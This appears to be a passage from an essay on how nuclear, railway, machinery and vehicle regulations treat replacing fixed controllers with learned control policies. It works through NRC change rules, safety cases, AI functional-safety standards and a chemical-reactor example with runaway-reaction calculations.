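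By the early 1990s, analogue equipment was wearing out and owners struggled to find spare parts. In 1992 NRC staff proposed requiring approval for essentially every digital replacement of safety-related equipment, because software might fail in ways nobody had evaluated. NRC's *Use of NUMARC/EPRI TR-102348, Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (1995), better known as Generic Letter 95-02, lists the staff's concerns, starting with identical software in redundant channels, which are parallel circuits that measure the same quantity. Identical software can make all the channels fail at once, as with the spare copy of the lander's program.

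The 1995 letter was less strict than the proposal. Owners had to consider software failure, including failure in every channel at once, but they needed no approval if such a failure could cause only types of malfunction that had already been evaluated. The NRC thought owners could reach that conclusion for many simple systems, but it expected digital changes to the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, to need review.

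The letter also let owners go ahead without applying if they were sure the digital equipment was safer but unsure by how much, and required them to apply if they couldn't tell whether it was more or less safe. The burden of proof therefore fell on the owner who wanted the new equipment. Under such a rule, even the learned controller with the better failure log in the earlier example might need approval, because the plausible range for its unlisted share reached the break-even point.

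An industry guideline had suggested that owners look for new failures at the level of the whole system, but the NRC insisted that they analyse the digital equipment they were installing. At a high enough level, every fault in a shutdown system looks like the familiar failure to shut down, so an owner could have concluded that the new equipment introduced no new failures.

### How the test changed

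In 1999 the NRC changed the rule's wording from a malfunction "of a different type" to one "with a different result". A new cause of failure no longer triggers an application if its effect has already been evaluated. For example, if analysts have already evaluated what happens when a pump stops, a software fault that stops the pump does not produce a different result. But if the fault stops the pump and its spare together, and the analysts evaluated only one of them stopping, the result may be new. A discussion draft, NRC (2019), identifies such shared software failures as the particular concern for digital changes. The 1999 wording classifies failures by effect, which suits a device with few outputs.

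NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) relaxed the test further. An owner no longer has to consider the effects of a shared software failure after showing that the failure is unlikely enough. It must be much less likely than the single faults in the safety analysis, and about as likely as the common causes that the analysis leaves out, such as calibration errors. No practical test could measure so low a rate, so the owner may rely on a written judgement about the design, the quality of the development process and experience in use. Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in another. The guidance doesn't extend to replacing the reactor protection system.

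*New Ways to Address the Potential for CCF*, by NRC engineers Rahn and Morton (2018), describes a device that could pass. It has no microprocessor, performs a single function, and has so few input combinations that engineers can test them all. A timer independent of the software monitors it for hangs. The paper lists digital relays and control-room chiller controls among the changes an owner might make this way.

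A learned policy would score poorly on design. *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018) recommends more research on exhaustive testing, in which engineers try every combination of inputs and internal states. A device with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 combinations. A network that reads five sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 10¹⁸. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 36,500 years.

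When a plant does apply, the NRC's policy, revised in 2023, requires it to show that each shared digital failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or isn't significant to the plant's risk (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). Otherwise the plant needs a *diverse means*, other equipment that can do the job and is unlikely to suffer the same failure. Operators may operate this equipment by hand if they have time. NRC staff had asked for this flexibility, including the option of having no diverse automatic backup, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022).

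The tests for novelty have so far remained in place despite a much broader push for deregulation. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is a proposed rule of more than 550 pages, published on 16 July 2026 and open for comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It would let owners use calculated risk, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change makes known accidents and malfunctions at most minimally more likely. It would keep the tests for new accidents and new results. Treating these separately makes sense because a risk calculation leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of.

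### Benefits and costs of the nuclear test

The benefit of review is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents that unreviewed designs would have caused. But there is some evidence that owners needed checking. Rahn and Morton report that NRC inspectors found inadequate evaluations of whether digital changes could produce new results or make malfunctions more likely.

Thomas and Scarola write that the problem of shared digital failures led some operators to put off upgrades and keep analogue systems running through expensive maintenance, while suppliers and spare parts dwindled. Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* describes the rules on shared software failures and 50.59 as the greatest regulatory barrier to digitization. Approval of a digital upgrade at the Oconee plant in South Carolina took from January 2008 to January 2010.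 It required 142 document submissions and four audits, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A speaker at a later NRC meeting said Oconee's new protection system was "working magnificently", though one satisfied user's report is little evidence about rare failures.

The NRC then created a faster route to approval, but Idaho National Laboratory found that owners remained reluctant because none wanted the risks of going first. In January 2026, more than thirty years after the generic letter, NRC (2026) announced the first approval for an operating plant to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. The plant, Limerick in Pennsylvania, has two reactors that entered service in 1986 and 1990. Review took about three years from December 2022, when the NRC accepted the application. Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved* puts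 the cost of the project at $167 million.

Delay can also make a plant less safe. Digital equipment can check itself continuously, whereas staff may test analogue equipment only once per refuelling. The protective device described earlier, with 2 hidden failures per million hours and a yearly test, fails on 0.88 percent of demands. A digital version with the same hardware failure rate that detected 90 percent of hidden faults immediately would fail on only 0.09 percent. A software fault would cancel this gain only if it disabled the device on more than about one demand in 127.

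With two redundant devices, the allowance for software failure is much smaller. If one hardware failure in ten has a common cause, the analogue pair fails on only about one demand in 1,040. Shared software then cancels the gain from self-testing if it disables both devices on more than about one demand in 1,150. The NRC was right to worry most about redundant channels, though old equipment also carries a risk, as the industry argued.

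### European railways

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system's total risk to be no higher than that of a comparable existing one. "Globally" means that one risk may rise if others fall by more. Suppose the expected deaths on a metro line over 50 years are 4 from collisions and 1 from its doors, and a new control system changes these to 1 and 2. The total falls from 5 to 3, so the system passes. Under the nuclear test, the same change would go to the regulator if the new door accidents were of a type that nobody had evaluated. GAMAB considers only expected harm, so it shares the weaknesses of the view that only expected harm matters.

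European Union law adds a test of significance. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a railway company that plans a change affecting safety has to judge whether the change is *significant*, using six criteria:

- the worst credible result of a failure, taking account of outside safeguards;
- novelty, both for the industry and for the company;
- complexity;
- whether the company can monitor the change in use and intervene;
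- whether it can go back to the old system;
- how the change adds to recent ones that the company judged too small to be significant.

The regulation gives no weights or scores, so the company relies on expert judgement and records its reasons. A significant change needs a full risk assessment, which an independent body checks. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk directly.

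A learned controller will often have to take the last of these routes, a direct estimate, because few established codes cover it and a comparison works only if the similar system has already proved safe in use under similar conditions. A direct estimate can be difficult when failures are rare. For a technical fault that could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the European design target is one failure per billion operating hours, a rate far too low for testing to demonstrate.

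The NRC's eight conditions do not include monitoring or reversibility, but both matter for learned policies. If a company can watch a new controller closely and return to the old one within seconds, it can discover failures that it had not listed in advance while limiting the harm they do. Reversibility helps less if a single failure can kill someone before the company switches back.

### Building a safety case

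A change rule decides who must review a replacement. The owner still needs a safety case to show that it is safe.

Suppose a PID law adjusts the cooling water of a stirred chemical reactor to hold a heat-releasing reaction at 80°C. A separate emergency trip, with its own sensor, logic and valve, stops the feed at 95°C. The owner wants to replace the PID law with a learned policy and keep the trip. The safety case's main claim is that the reactor will be acceptably safe within stated limits on feed rate and cooling-water temperature. The argument divides this into three smaller claims: the policy seldom drives the temperature up to the trip, the trip works when needed, and the policy creates no hazard that the trip misses. The evidence includes simulations, plant trials, records of trip tests and a hazard analysis.

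Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, with boxes for the claims, the reasoning and the context. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, drew an early one for a system that keeps learning in use. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and it rests on four others:

1. The system is in a safe configuration.
2. It can change its behaviour safely in response to a reward or a punishment.
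3. If it can't do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
4. That state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli left the evidence for later work. If the policy is frozen, the second claim applies to each retraining, because that is when the behaviour changes. They also call for monitoring that detects a drift towards danger before an accident. On the reactor, operators could track how close the temperature comes to 95°C before any trip occurs. Bragg and Habli also warn that excessive safety constraints might reduce overall safety.

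The University of York's 2021 AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives more guidance on evidence. It has six stages, and the team writes part of the safety argument at each one.

| Stage | What it could involve for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Scope | State what the policy controls, under which conditions, and what surrounds it |
| Safety requirements | Keep the temperature between 75 and 88°C during listed disturbances |
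| Data | Include fouled cooling surfaces, warm cooling water and faulty sensors |
| Learning | Justify the network and the reward, and record the training runs |
| Verification | Have other people test the policy on cases kept out of training |
| Deployment | Check it on the plant's own hardware, with real delays and a working fallback |

The York researchers designed AMLAS mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, so a team using reinforcement learning has to adapt it, especially the stage on data. The method also depends on complete requirements. If nobody thinks to set a minimum temperature, the policy can pass every later stage and still be dangerous.

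UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses gaps in a safety case with long lists of topics that the case should cover. It also requires the manufacturer to define indicators that would reveal a false assumption during use. If the reactor's safety case assumes that the trip acts less than once in five years, two trips in a month should prompt a review of the case. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum accident rate, so a company can follow the standard and still disagree with a regulator about whether the risk is acceptable.

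The writers of a safety case can also become too confident in it, because they know from the start which conclusion they need. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed critical dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after some thirty years of service. People could easily make the same assumption about a learned policy with an excellent average score. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against the safety claim as well as check the evidence for it.

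### Standards for learned components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and marks it as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. A team may still use the technique if it explains why and the assessor agrees. The entry has little bearing on replacing a fixed controller with a learned one, because correcting a fault is a different task from running a reactor.

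ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, is more useful here because it sorts applications by how they connect to a safety function. A learned emergency trip would be part of the safety function and act automatically, so it belongs in the most demanding category. A learned temperature controller is outside the safety function but can affect it by triggering the trip more often, so it belongs in a lower category. The lowest category is for AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on safety.

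The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first. They aren't enough for the second, but engineers can find additional methods that give the required assurance. No known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small network with a proof about its outputs might fall into the second class, while a large network that interprets camera images may fall into the third. The report only gives guidance, but ISO and IEC have worked on a successor, TS 22440, that contains requirements.

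For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the older standards on electronic faults and functional insufficiencies to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years. All these documents help a team organise its evidence and spot omissions, but they don't provide a way to measure how many failures remain unlisted.

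### European machinery and vehicle law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation does not define this phrase. It clearly covers a safety component that keeps learning in use, but a manufacturer could argue that a network frozen after training no longer evolves. That reading would exempt the most common kind of learned policy from outside assessment, even though such a policy can also fail in ways nobody listed.

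Under the same regulation's change rule, someone who alters a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the alteration creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection. Like the NRC's test, the rule treats a new hazard separately from an increased risk, but it applies only when the existing protection is no longer enough.

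European vehicle law has moved further from inspecting parts. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) describes Regulation 2022/1426 as Europe's first framework for approving automated driving systems and identifies three departures from traditional approval. Manufacturers limit the conditions in which the system may drive. Regulators test the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios, because they can't verify it by inspecting each component. Road tests and monitoring after sale continue the assessment, so the boundary between testing and ordinary use disappears. United Nations vehicle regulators have been developing similar but broader rules, which include a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use.

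Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about these systems and that the public have become subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory". This description is largely right, and the limits of testing make the situation hard to avoid. The European regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing that a system meets this target before sale would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Regulators also monitor airliners and medicines after approval, so learning from use is not wrong in itself.

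Consent is the harder part of the criticism, because a cyclist beside an automated car has not agreed to take part in a trial, as a patient in a drug trial has. Nobody can ask every cyclist, but regulators can adopt other protections from medical trials, such as limiting the number of vehicles at first, deciding in advance which results would stop the trial, and publishing what happens. Waymo's recall filings provide some of these protections, but the sealed Dutch review of Tesla's system does not.

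### A learned controller on a chemical reactor

The owner of the reactor can put these tests together. The railway criteria show how much depends on the trip.

| Criterion | Replace the PID law only | Replace the trip as well |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | A runaway reaction, if the fixed trip also fails | A runaway reaction |
| Novelty | New to the plant | New to the plant, in a role with little precedent |
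| Complexity | One network that sets one valve | Two networks that may share errors |
| Monitoring | Operators see the temperature and can count trips | A blind spot in the trip may stay hidden until the trip is needed |
| Reversibility | Operators can switch back to the PID law | Switching back comes too late once a runaway has started |

**How often the policy may need the trip.** Suppose the trip fails on one demand in 200 and the owner accepts one uncontrolled runaway per 1,000 years. The policy may then cause one demand every five years on average. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 15 reactor-years without a demand, or three years on five identical reactors. The fixed controller isn't a very high standard to match. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, doesn't let an owner assume that an ordinary controller has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000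 hours, or about 11 years. The designers of the trip therefore already had to allow for failures of the PID controller.

If the owner stops the trial at the second demand, the chance of an uncontrolled runaway by then is about 1 percent. The policy should therefore run first in simulation, then beside the PID law, calculating valve positions that aren't applied. This second step reveals strange commands at little risk, but it can't show how the policy would cope with the results of its own mistakes.

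**Whether the policy can cause a new result.** The policy controls only the cooling valve, so an analyst can list its harmful effects. Too little cooling leads to the trip. Rapid swings wear out the valve and strain the vessel. Too much cooling can be the most dangerous error in this kind of reactor, because the feed reacts slowly in a cold reactor and accumulates.

Suppose a full charge of feed would heat the contents by 150°C if it all reacted without cooling, and the contents begin to decompose at 140°C. At 80°C, about 10 percent of a charge is unreacted at any time. If the cooling fails, the trip stops the feed at 95°C, and the remaining 10 percent adds at most 15°C, for a peak of 110°C. Suppose instead that the policy lets the reactor cool to 60°C and 60 percent of a charge accumulates. If the reaction then speeds up faster than the cooling can remove heat, the contents can reach 60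 + 0.6 × 150 = 150°C. The trip still stops the feed at 95°C, as designed, but the vessel already holds enough unreacted feed to heat the contents past 140°C.

A PID controller could cause the same accident if its sensor read too high. If the original hazard analysis covered overcooling, the policy adds no new result under the NRC's wording, though it may make a known one more likely. If the analysis missed overcooling, the proposed replacement has exposed an existing gap. A fixed interlock that stops the feed below 75°C removes most of the danger with either controller.

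**What would justify the replacement.** The owner should have:

- a measured benefit over a well-tuned PID law, such as steadier quality or less energy;
- a hazard analysis that covers every harmful movement of the valve, with a fixed safeguard for each serious one;
- a trip whose sensor, logic and valve are independent of the policy;
- trial results showing that demands on both the trip and the feed interlock stay within their limits;
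- a PID law that remains installed, and operators who practise returning to it;
- a frozen policy, with a new assessment after each retraining.

A proof that the policy keeps a simulated reactor within its limits would strengthen the safety case and might shorten the trial, but it could not replace the trial.

A sensor shared by the policy and the trip would be enough to block the change, since one wrong reading could cause the runaway and hide it from the trip. A harmful result that no fixed safeguard covers would also block it. The owner should also stop if the policy needs the trip more often than the limit allows, or if nobody can say whether the reactor would be more or less safe. Under the 1995 nuclear letter, that last doubt would send the change to the regulator. A private owner who only wants a small saving in cooling water has little reason to accept that doubt.

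The earlier calculation assumed that the trip fails independently of the controller. That may not hold if a learned trip replaces the fixed one, because two policies trained on the same simulator may misjudge the same situation. If one in ten of the controller's failures also makes the learned trip fail, and the controller still fails once in five years, an uncontrolled runaway occurs about once in 48 years instead of once in 1,000. Making the trip more reliable in other situations would barely change that rate.

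The evidence is also harder to collect. Showing that the trip fails on fewer than one demand in 200 takes 600 realistic demands without a failure. Testing a working reactor this way would mean repeatedly bringing it close to a runaway, so nearly all of these tests would use a simulator, perhaps the one that produced the shared error. Under the NRC's 2023 policy, an applicant who couldn't rule out a shared failure of this importance would have to add a diverse means of protection, and the obvious choice on this reactor would be the fixed trip that the owner had removed.

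The owner could instead keep the fixed trip and add a learned one, wired so that either can stop the feed and neither can block the other. The learned trip might recognise a developing runaway at 85°C from the pattern of several readings. Its unlisted failures would then be either missed early warnings, which leave the fixed trip in place, or unnecessary stops, which waste production.
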